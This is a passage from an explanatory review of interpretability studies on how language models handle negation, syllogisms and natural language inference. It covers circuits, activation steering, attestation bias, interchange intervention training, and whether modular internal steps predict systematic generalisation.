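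The same model did much better when it had to continue a story. In one story, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning maths, and the text stops just as he finds out that his new school requires calculus. Across 74 sets of three such stories, InstructGPT's continuations made sense 92% of the time without worked examples and 95% with them. So the low NLI scores don't show that the model lacked a way to process negation. It may have had one but not applied it to premises and hypotheses in a prompt.

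### Newer models still repeat the answer they should avoid

Models have improved much since then, but negation still causes errors. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and negated them. Any city except Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

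When the models changed their answer, they nearly always gave one of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

This task differs from NLI. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the usual question instead. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but the questions are still unusual. The scores show that current models often fail to act on "not", but we can't infer from them how often the same models would misjudge the cowboy sentences.

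### A circuit for syllogisms

Most intervention studies of logic in generative models also use tasks other than NLI. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, completes this syllogism:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The right continuation is C, and the tempting one is B. GPT-2 Medium preferred C in about two thirds of cases. Kim and colleagues propose that it gets there as follows:

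1. Some attention heads in early layers favour B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads match the second B to the first and collect information about the repeated term.
3. A head in layer 11, working at the position of C, reads that information and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry information from the position of C to the end of the prompt, and C overtakes B.

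To find these heads, they replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so B becomes the right continuation. They then restored the original activation in one part of the network at a time and measured how far the preference for C returned. Restoring the head in layer 11 had a strong effect. Its output, translated into letters, lowered the score of whichever letter the head was reading, and this held for all 26 letters. In that respect, the head resembles a step in an algorithm more than a list of memorised cases.

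Kim and colleagues also replaced the outputs of attention heads with their averages. Performance fell when they did this to the heads in the circuit, but not when they did it to all the other heads, so they call the circuit necessary and sufficient. Other circuits might also be sufficient, as the searches in GPT-2 for name completion showed.

It's less clear that the circuit does logic. C is also the only term that occurs just once in the prompt, so a rule that suppresses repeated terms would select it without using the logical relations between the terms. The same rule would select C in "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C does not follow. Kim and colleagues scored only valid syllogisms, and replacing the second B removes both the repetition and the logical link, so their interventions can't show which explanation is right. They describe the circuit as a kind of error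 correction, unlike the abstract rules of inference that a human expert would apply.

GPT-2 does not suppress repeated terms consistently. There are 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever the terms mean. In each, the shared term occurs twice in the premises and the correct answer occurs once, so a general rule of suppressing repeated terms should work equally well on all 15. But GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which accuracy was at least 60%, and for one other form.

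When Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words, the circuit remained necessary. It was also largely sufficient for syllogisms with true premises, such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal". With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit alone could not restore the model's performance, so other heads must contribute.

In a further test, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject, the A of the syllogism, which should not affect the choice between B and C. With letters, the preference for C stayed the same on average. With words, it fell by 0.66 on the paper's log scale, though the results varied widely (a spread of 1.27). They conclude that knowledge about particular words contaminates the formal mechanism.

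Compatible patterns appeared in two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.2 1B. In two small Qwen models, the suppression happened at the end of the prompt instead. The largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 family, the roles of individual heads became harder to describe as the models got larger.

### Can steering remove the influence of content?

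Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, moved to a task that is closer to NLI. The model reads a whole syllogism and judges whether it is valid. Half the problem is to ignore whether the sentences are plausible:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. So all apples are fruits. | All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions. |
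| Invalid | All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. So all edible fruits are fruits. | All apples are institutions. All vegetations are institutions. So all apples are vegetations. |

The *content effect* is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible. It was 44 points for Llama 3.2 1B and about 5 points for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B.

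*Activation steering* can reduce the content effect by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. The vector was the average of the states that led to correct answers minus the average of those that led to wrong ones. With the best steering strength for each model, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58% to 74% and its content effect fell from 44 points to 6. Gemma 2 9B's content effect fell from 8.5 points to 1.9, but its accuracy also fell slightly. Two of the eight models did not improve.

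Valentino and colleagues found that adding the vector generally made models more accurate on invalid arguments, while subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. Moving along the vector thus seems largely to change how readily a model answers "valid". This is a simpler explanation than a formal step and a content bias lying along different directions, which would let one remove the bias and leave the logic. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best setting subtracted the vector, pushing the model away from the states that had led to correct answers.

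If a model answers "valid" too often or too seldom, correcting that bias raises accuracy. It also lowers the content effect, because half of that measure is the gap between valid and invalid arguments. Both improvements can occur even if plausibility influences the model's answers as much as before. Reporting the gap between plausible and implausible arguments separately would make it easier to judge whether that influence has decreased.

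For the two models that had not improved, Valentino and colleagues let the direction of the push depend on the argument. Their most successful method compares the model's current state with stored states from the training arguments. If most of the closest stored states came from valid arguments, it pushes the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Llama 3.2 3B rose from 78% to 93%.

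In effect, this method uses a second classifier to read the answer from the model's state, then steers the model towards that answer. The gain shows that the state contained more information about validity than the model's answers reflected, much as a probe could read the direction of the context from BART before BART's labels reflected it. The gain doesn't show that the model computes validity in a separate step. The training and test arguments also seem to come from the same syllogism templates, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising them.

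Results on other tasks were mixed. Steering with the fixed vectors from the syllogisms raised Llama 3.2 1B's score from 49.6% to 53.6% on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%. If steering had isolated a general ability to reason formally, we would expect it to help more consistently.

### Answering from memory instead of the premise

In these syllogism studies, world knowledge interferes with something that at least resembles formal reasoning. On NLI, it may sometimes replace that reasoning entirely. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs like "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, such as "resided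 in", so that the premise no longer entailed the hypothesis. A model that reasons from the premise should stop answering "entailment".

The models often still judged that a random premise entailed the hypothesis, especially when they had separately judged the hypothesis to be true. They were about twice as likely to make this mistake with such hypotheses as with others (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). When McKenna and colleagues checked by hand, about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, but that alone is unlikely to double the error rate.

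They call this *attestation bias* because the model seems to favour statements attested in its training text. The bias can make a model look much better at inference than it is. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that says yes whenever the second statement is true will get this pair right. It will get the reversed pair wrong, because "Google bought YouTube" is also true but does not follow from "Google owns YouTube".

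McKenna and colleagues therefore split the pairs according to whether the bias gives the correct label. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Bias gives the right label | Bias gives the wrong label | Right label, names masked | Wrong label, names masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

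Masking replaces names with labels like "location X", which leaves the inference unchanged but makes the fact harder to recall. Masking narrowed the gap for all three models. McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names with other real names, which made the models miss many entailments. GPT-3.5 found 92% of the entailments in the original sentences but only 55% with common names from the news.

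A second bias bears directly on word relations. The models were more likely to answer "entailment" when the verb phrase in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis. Narrow terms tend to be rarer than broad ones ("sprint" is rarer than "run"), so comparing frequencies often gives the same answer as finding the lexical relation. When McKenna and colleagues masked the names and made the premises random, this bias made false answers of "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely. The DAS experiment on BERT similarly left open the possibility that the network tracks how general each noun is instead of comparing the nouns' meanings.

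*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use attestation bias. It has the model generate factually true versions of a question, then combines the answers as extra evidence about the original. The method depends on the model still having the bias.

All of this evidence concerns the behaviour of models from around 2023, and current models may be less biased. The errors also don't rule out separate steps. A model might work out the relation between two phrases correctly and then give more weight to its memory of the hypothesis. Researchers have to look at a model's internal states to tell whether it does this or never compares the phrases at all.

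### What interventions reveal about "not"

Two studies from 2026 examined this question for negation, and both found that a model can process "not" internally and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two possible continuations. The models chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of those with it, where guessing would give 50%. Yet adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

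Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in later layers that promote words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they stopped the later layers from moving information to the end of the prompt, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They conclude that the models have the ability but shortcuts hide it. Shortcuts are at best part of the explanation, because the intervention removed only about a third of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B, even though they chose the layer that gave the best result.

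They also asked how the models reach a correct answer. A model might suppress the words that fit "amphibian", or it might first build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use that to find an answer. That representation would be an intermediate result in much the same sense as the value *forward* in INFER.

They favour the second, with some suppression alongside it. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about "not" reaches the negated phrase by about layer 4, and attention around layer 14 then carries information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. Translated into words, the output of these attention layers often promotes the opposite of the phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Zhou and colleagues found words related to the negated meaning among the ten most promoted for over 80% of examples, and words related to the original term among the most suppressed for over 30%.

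The two percentages are hard to compare because far more words are related to "not in Asia" than to "Asia", and one match in any of nine layers was enough to count. The swaps are better evidence that later layers use this information, because replacing the attention output with the one from the prompt without "not" could change the model's choice. But both prompts were versions of the same question, so this test can't distinguish a state that already held the answer "mammal" from one that held "not an amphibian".

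Yoon and colleagues came to a different conclusion about Gemma 3 12B, using their questions about capitals and other facts. Adding a negation changed the state at the end of the prompt in a similar way whatever the question was. Subtracting the average change in the middle layers restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Gemma therefore seems to have a general signal that a question is negated, separate from its content, which later layers use. This signal is the closest counterpart in a recent model to INFER's check for "not".

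After the signal, some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, while others retrieve more about the kind of answer required. Certain neurons then promote a default answer of that kind, such as Paris for capitals, largely regardless of which answer the model has to avoid. This process doesn't look like INFER, and the model is especially likely to repeat the original answer when that answer is also the default.

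The team also used DAS to find one subspace for the kind of answer and another for the preference among answers of that kind. Negation shifted the preference subspace but left the other largely unchanged. This experiment separated two kinds of information about the answer, whereas the MoNLI experiment separated the nouns from "not".

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. "Not a gas" leaves a small set of alternatives that a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city in the world. Both studies still find that "not" first affects the words it applies to, and that the combined information then reaches the end of the prompt. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that patching in GPT-2 Small also points to a small, consistent set of attention heads.

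Yoon and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to give stock answers. Ordinary training on negated questions raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% on questions from the same source. But within each category, Gemma now gave the same answer about 92% of the time, which a test that only counted changed answers would have missed. On questions from other sources whose original answer was the one Gemma usually switched to, the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 19%.

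### The swap that would test a current model

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that repeats the MoNLI or MQNLI interventions on a current language model. The negation studies are similar, but their tasks require the model to supply a word or a fact, so it does not have to compare two nouns and then reverse the result.

MoNLI would suit such a study. Its sentences describe anonymous people in photos, so a model is unlikely to have memorized whether "The three children are not holding flowers" is true. This would largely remove attestation bias, although the model's answers could still depend on which of the two nouns is more common. As with BERT, researchers would have to swap states between plain and negated pairs, and check whether a state encodes the relation between the two nouns or only the nouns themselves.

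A finer test could use swaps on ScoNe to show which of the two programs by She and colleagues a model follows, the one that keeps a separate record for each negation or the one that counts the negations that apply. The base would be the cowboy pair with "no way" and "not", where both negations apply and the label is neutral. The source would be the pair in which the cowboy did not fear anything, where the single negation doesn't apply and the label is also neutral. If the model keeps separate records, copying only the record for the first negation leaves one negation that applies, and the answer should change to entailment. If it keeps a count, copying the count changes it from two to zero, and the answer should stay neutral.

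## Do separable steps make a network generalise systematically?

Geiger, Richardson and Potts changed the title of their 2020 paper so that it no longer included the claim that modular representation underlies systematic generalisation, but the idea is still common. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread assumption that a model will succeed at a generalisation task if and only if it has learned a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task.

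"If and only if" combines the claims that modules are necessary for systematic generalisation and that they are sufficient for it. A weaker claim is that modules help predict systematic generalisation. We could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### What would count as evidence?

If modules are necessary, every network that generalises systematically has them. A single network that handles new combinations correctly without any reusable intermediate result would refute this. But researchers would have to show that the network has no modules, not just that they failed to find any.

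A network that has modules but fails on new combinations would show that modules are not sufficient for systematic generalisation. Researchers have to look for the modules on familiar inputs, because a network cannot reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the new combinations without labelling them correctly.

The predictive claim can hold even if some modular networks fail to generalise and some non-modular ones succeed. Knowing about modules has to help us predict which networks, or which of a network's answers, will be right on unfamiliar inputs. It also has to predict this better than evidence that is easier to get, such as the network's confidence.

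Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that modules cause a network to generalise, since better pretraining could produce both. To test this, researchers have to give some networks a module and compare them with others that didn't receive it.

### Training a network to respond to swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a way to do this, which they first released as a preprint in 2021. *Interchange intervention training* teaches a network to respond to swaps as an algorithm would:

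1. Choose a variable V in the algorithm and a location L in the network.
2. Perform an interchange intervention at L, and make the matching swap in the algorithm.
3. Adjust the network's weights by gradient descent so that the network's output after the swap moves closer to the algorithm's.

With C for the algorithm and N for the network, the training minimises:

Σ<sub>b,s</sub> Loss(C<sub>V←s</sub>(b), N<sub>L←s</sub>(b))

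If this sum is zero over all bases b and sources s, every swap gives the algorithm's output. Interchange intervention training changes the network's weights to fit a fixed location, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) uses nearly the same objective to learn where to intervene in a network whose weights stay fixed. In interchange intervention training, the gradient passes back through both the base and source runs, so the weights below L receive two gradient contributions for each swap.

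Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that computes "p and q":

H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q  
H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q  
output = H1 + H2 − 1

The output is above zero, meaning "true", only when p and q are both 1, so the network is correct on all four inputs. But if we take H1 to be p and H2 to be q, 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, for an IIA of 81.25%. For example, if the base is (0, 1) and we copy p from the source (1, 0), the algorithm has p = q = 1 and outputs "true", while the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false".

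A single training step on one failed swap fixes all six. It raises 0.45 to about 0.50 and 0.5 to about 0.55, and makes similarly small changes to the output stage. The network's answers to ordinary inputs stay the same.

### Near-perfect scores on MQNLI

Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to BERT on the hardest split of MQNLI, the dataset of sentences with several quantifiers. The split has 500,000 training examples, 60,000 development examples and 10,000 test examples. BERT trained only on complete sentences this time, whereas in the 2021 study it had also trained on labelled phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea".

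They chose the step of the natural logic algorithm that computes the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. In one example, the premise is "Every baker happily eats some stale bread" and the hypothesis is "Some angry baker does not eat some bread", meaning that this baker eats none. Anyone who happily eats some stale bread eats some bread, so the relation is forward entailment. The premise therefore implies that every baker eats some bread, so the label is contradiction. Replacing this relation with the one from a pair whose verb phrases are unrelated should change the label to neutral.

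The location was the vector above the premise's verb, at layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Geiger and colleagues picked 50,000 bases and paired each with 20 sources, aiming for half of the swaps to change the label. They compared this with two other ways of using the algorithm in training:

- In *multi-task training*, a linear classifier learns to predict the relation from the same vector, and BERT's weights adjust to help it.
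- In *data augmentation*, new training examples come from replacing the verb phrases in one example's text with those from another. The algorithm supplies the labels.

Interchange intervention training brought both BERT's accuracy and its IIA close to 100% when the location was at layer 6 or above. Accuracy was lower when the location was in the first few layers, perhaps because the vector above the verb did not yet contain enough information about the rest of the phrase. Data augmentation produced perfect accuracy but very low IIA. Geiger and colleagues report these results for "the evaluation set", without specifying whether this means the development set or the test set.

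In the 2021 study, BERT scored 54.51% on this split without labelled phrases, so the improvement is large. But the swaps also gave BERT information that the original training set lacks. If no training sentence combines a certain relation between the verb phrases with certain negations and subject quantifiers, a swap can create that combination inside BERT, and the algorithm then supplies the correct label. Data augmentation does the same in the text. Geiger and colleagues say that augmentation removes the problem of generalising beyond the training data, and the swaps must also remove it to some extent.

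The experiment therefore shows that BERT can learn both the module and the task, but not that the module was responsible for BERT's accuracy, since augmentation produced the same accuracy without a module at that location.

### Can a network generalise without modules?

Data augmentation filled the gaps in the training data, so the BERT trained with it didn't have to generalise to missing combinations, which the original split requires. Its performance therefore doesn't refute the claim that modules are necessary.

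The augmented BERT's low IIA is also only weak evidence that it has no module. Geiger and colleagues tested one relation in the column above one word. Interchange intervention training had put the relation there, but augmentation did not train the network to store it in the same place. In the 2021 study, the best location for the relation between object noun phrases was above the premise's adjective. The augmented BERT might store its relation above another word, spread it over several vectors, or keep it in a subspace that swapping the whole vector would not isolate. It might also use other intermediate results.

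The small network for "p and q" has the same problem. If we copy p along the direction in which it changes both neurons, as in the DAS example, and do the same for q, all 32 swaps succeed even before the extra training. The six failures came from assuming that H1 alone represents p. In this case, later computation could already use the information about p, and training moved that information to where the researchers had decided to look.

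No search can cover every possible alignment, and allowing every alignment would not help. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that almost any network that solves a task would then match any algorithm for it, so the claim that modules are necessary would be trivially true. To test that claim, researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of location and subspace count.

The claim is false for any *particular* module. The alternative to INFER that swaps the two nouns under "not" still labels every MoNLI pair correctly without computing INFER's intermediate result. CBOW's score of 95.5% on MoNLI's negated pairs suggests that some tests require even less.

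The more general claim that a network needs *some* reusable intermediate results is plausible for a task like MQNLI, because no network could store a separate answer for each of the more than 10²⁶ possible sentence pairs. But there are still many possibilities between a stored list and a set of clean steps, such as one rule for each family of words.

To test this directly, researchers would train many networks on the same data from different random starting points, without any training on swaps. They would then search every network for modules in the same way and check whether any that generalise lack them. None of the NLI studies described so far did this.

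### Can a network have modules and still fail?

Geiger and colleagues' experiment with images shows that separable steps are not enough to make a network generalise systematically. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training data leave out certain digits at each position. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3.

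The algorithm has one variable for each of the four digits. Geiger and colleagues aligned each variable with the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network. The table shows accuracy and IIA in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
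| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Swaps within one position only | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| The same plus multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

The fourth network has the highest IIA on the training data, yet gets almost every test example wrong. It has a separate, usable representation of the digit at each position. But its training data never had a 2 at the top right, and nothing in training required the network to represent a 2 there the same way as a 2 at the bottom left.

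Allowing swaps between positions fixed this. When the state for a 2 is copied from the bottom left to the top right, the network must treat the top-right digit as a 2, so the positions need a common code. These swaps also trained the network to handle a 2 at the top right, so they supplied missing information as well as structure, much as the swaps in MQNLI did.

The result is relevant to MoNLI because BERT followed INFER only within small groups of examples with few kinds of noun. If BERT encodes *forward* one way for food words and another way for dog words, it has modules in both groups, but what it learns about reversing the relation in one group may not carry over to the other.

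Interchange intervention training also had limited success in a navigation task. The network reads a command and a grid of coloured shapes, then outputs the moves that lead to the right shape. Combined with multi-task training, the method raised accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape from 56% to 80%, and on new combinations of size and shape from 42% to 75%. Accuracy rose from zero to only 15% when the target lay in a new direction, and from 6% to 26% when the route was longer than any in training. On these two tests, no more than 12% of swaps produced the right moves, so the structure that the network had learned mostly broke down where it was needed.

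So a network can have modules on familiar inputs and still fail to generalise systematically. It also has to use the same code for a module wherever the task requires that module, and compute the module's value correctly on new inputs.

### Networks with the steps built in

Designers can build the steps into a network's architecture to guarantee that it combines its intermediate results correctly. Yufei Feng and colleagues did this for natural logic in two networks. The first, in *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling*, has a memory for context and separate components for the operations of natural logic. It predicts one of MacCartney and Manning's seven relations for each word. The later network, in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, predicts a relation for each phrase of the hypothesis.

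Such networks can still reach the right label through the wrong steps. The relation from "moving" to "dancing" is reverse, so "The children are moving" and "The children are dancing" are neutral. A network that wrongly classified the two words as independent would also answer neutral, and because that label is correct, training would not correct the mistake. The mistake would produce a wrong label only under "not", where reverse becomes forward but independence stays the same.

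Feng and colleagues try to prevent these errors with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different sequences of relations and is rewarded for those that work. During training, a revision procedure also uses outside knowledge about words to change some of the chosen relations, so that the network finds sound steps more often and faster.

This network scored 95.1% on new combinations of quantifier and word replacement, compared with 69.2% for BERT. When the test sentences also contained adverbs or prepositional phrases, its score fell to about 61%. Yanaka and colleagues had found the same weakness in BERT when they put "Slowly" or "Near the shore" at the start of a sentence. The rules of natural logic don't depend on such phrases, so the errors probably arise when the network selects the relations it applies the rules to.

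The network also scored lower than BERT on ordinary sentences. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) reports SNLI scores of 87.8% for the network, 90.8% for BERT and 81.2% for the earlier network.

Stacey and colleagues avoided most of this loss with a simpler kind of step. Their method, SLR-NLI, cuts the hypothesis into spans, each ending in a noun phrase, and also considers longer spans made from neighbouring ones. For "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", the shortest spans are "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". BERT compares the premise with each span while the rest of the hypothesis is hidden. Two detectors then judge whether the span contradicts the premise and whether it adds something the premise doesn't imply. Fixed rules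 turn these judgements into a label:

- If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
- Otherwise, if any span adds something new, the label is neutral.
- Otherwise, the label is entailment.

The training data have labels only for whole sentences, so the method applies the rules in reverse. An entailment example must have no contradicting or neutral spans, and a neutral example must have at least one neutral span and no contradicting ones. A contradiction example must have at least one contradicting span, and its other spans can be of any kind.

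With the full SNLI training set, SLR-NLI scored 90.33%, only slightly below BERT's 90.77%. Stacey and colleagues also trained both systems on just 1,000 examples, from either SNLI or SICK, a smaller NLI dataset. The table shows their accuracy in per cent:

| Training examples | Test set | BERT | SLR-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 73.90 | 74.05 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 48.46 | 54.76 |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.19 | 52.23 |
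| SNLI | HANS | 50.27 | 50.00 |
| SICK | SICK | 81.11 | 81.33 |
| SICK | SNLI | 38.17 | 46.88 |
| SICK | MNLI | 39.72 | 46.51 |
| SICK | HANS | 53.22 | 50.61 |

Span decisions helped on MNLI, and with training on SICK they also helped on SNLI. When trained on SNLI, SLR-NLI also used human explanations that marked the important words in each hypothesis, which could account for some of its advantage. SICK has no such explanations, so the gains in the lower half of the table can't come from them. Scores near 47% are still low for a task with three labels.

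There was no gain on HANS, which tests pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so the label depends on who did what to whom. Stacey and colleagues say that looking at smaller spans does not help further here, and acknowledge that each judgement about a span is as opaque as any neural network's and may rely on shortcuts. Negation would normally fall inside a span, as in "is not carrying a surfboard", so this design leaves negation, the step that interests us most, to BERT.

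In both designs, the built-in steps helped with some changes in the data but not others. These steps determine how a network combines its intermediate results, but those results can still be wrong.

### Do networks reuse their parts?

Systematic generalisation is supposed to work by using old parts in new combinations. Researchers have tested for this outside NLI by looking for the group of weights or neurons that performs a subtask and checking where else the network uses it. Such a group is a different kind of module from an intermediate result, so the findings are only indirect evidence about networks like BERT.

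Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, learn an on-off mask over a trained network's weights to find the group responsible for a particular function. They report that common networks fail to reuse these groups where we would expect them to. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, find that networks often solve subtasks with separate groups of weights, and that removing one group can leave the others working. These findings are compatible because a network can have specialised parts without using the same part everywhere it would be useful.

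Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried to combine such parts directly. They trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols, then found a circuit for each of ten operations by learning which neurons to keep and replacing the activity of the others with its average. For the string A B C, three of the operations give:

- *repeat*: A B C A B C
- *reverse*: C B A
- *echo*: A B C C

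Neither the circuit for *repeat* nor the one for *reverse* could perform *echo*, but a circuit with the neurons of both solved 78% of the *echo* problems. This makes some sense, since *echo* copies the string, as *repeat* does at first, then outputs the last symbol, which *reverse* outputs first.

Combining circuits could also reduce accuracy. The circuit for *reverse* solved up to 96% of *reverse* problems, but only 45% after Mondorf and colleagues merged it with the circuit for *swap*, which exchanges the first and last symbols. The circuits for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* had more neurons in common than most, yet they did relatively poorly on one another's tasks.

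The full network had already trained on *echo*, so the success with *echo* does not show systematic generalisation. Merging the circuits recovered an ability that the network had, which suggests that its operations share some parts. This leaves open whether a network can use these parts to perform an operation it has never seen.

### Can modules predict which answers will be right?

Huang and colleagues tested the predictive claim with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model Meta released in 2024. They first used DAS to find where the model keeps a variable of a known algorithm on familiar kinds of input. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the answer but made the model less accurate, and tried to predict which of its answers were right.

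Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the variable still works on a new input. In one task, which researchers also studied in GPT-2, the model must complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. The variable records whether that name came first or second. For a new sentence, the method copies the variable's state into several sentences that the model has already completed correctly. If the state means "first", the model should now complete each of them with the name that appears first in it. The more often it does, the higher the method's estimate of the chance that the model's answer to the new sentence is right.

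Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the vector at the end of the prompt. They measured each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows one changed setting for each of the five tasks, with the best version of the confidence score:

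| Task | Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
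| Following an instruction to withhold knowledge of *Harry Potter* | rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings. The probe did very well on some tasks with familiar inputs, scoring 0.955 for prices and 0.940 for *Harry Potter*, but it lost much of that ability when the inputs changed. Many features of a network's state correlate with correct answers in familiar conditions, and Huang and colleagues found that the features the model uses are more likely to remain informative in new conditions.

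The advantage was large for prices and names, where researchers know the algorithm well, and smaller for exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. The method also requires extra runs of the model for every prediction. Part of its success may come from checking an answer several times, since an uncertain answer is more likely to change from one context to the next. The main comparison doesn't include a simpler way of doing repeated checks, such as asking the same question in several wordings and counting how often the answers agree.

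None of the tasks is NLI, and most of the changes affect the background of a problem, such as the currency format, rather than combine familiar parts in a new way. The study also predicts one model's individual answers, not which of several networks will generalise. In the image experiment, the network with the highest IIA on its training data was one of those that failed on the test, so high IIA on training data may not identify the network that will generalise.

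Huang and colleagues found that locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions. However, some states in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The state that DAS found in BERT at layer 9 could be another such case. If it holds only the two nouns, it may be intact even when BERT misjudges their relation. A state that held the relation itself should predict BERT's errors better.
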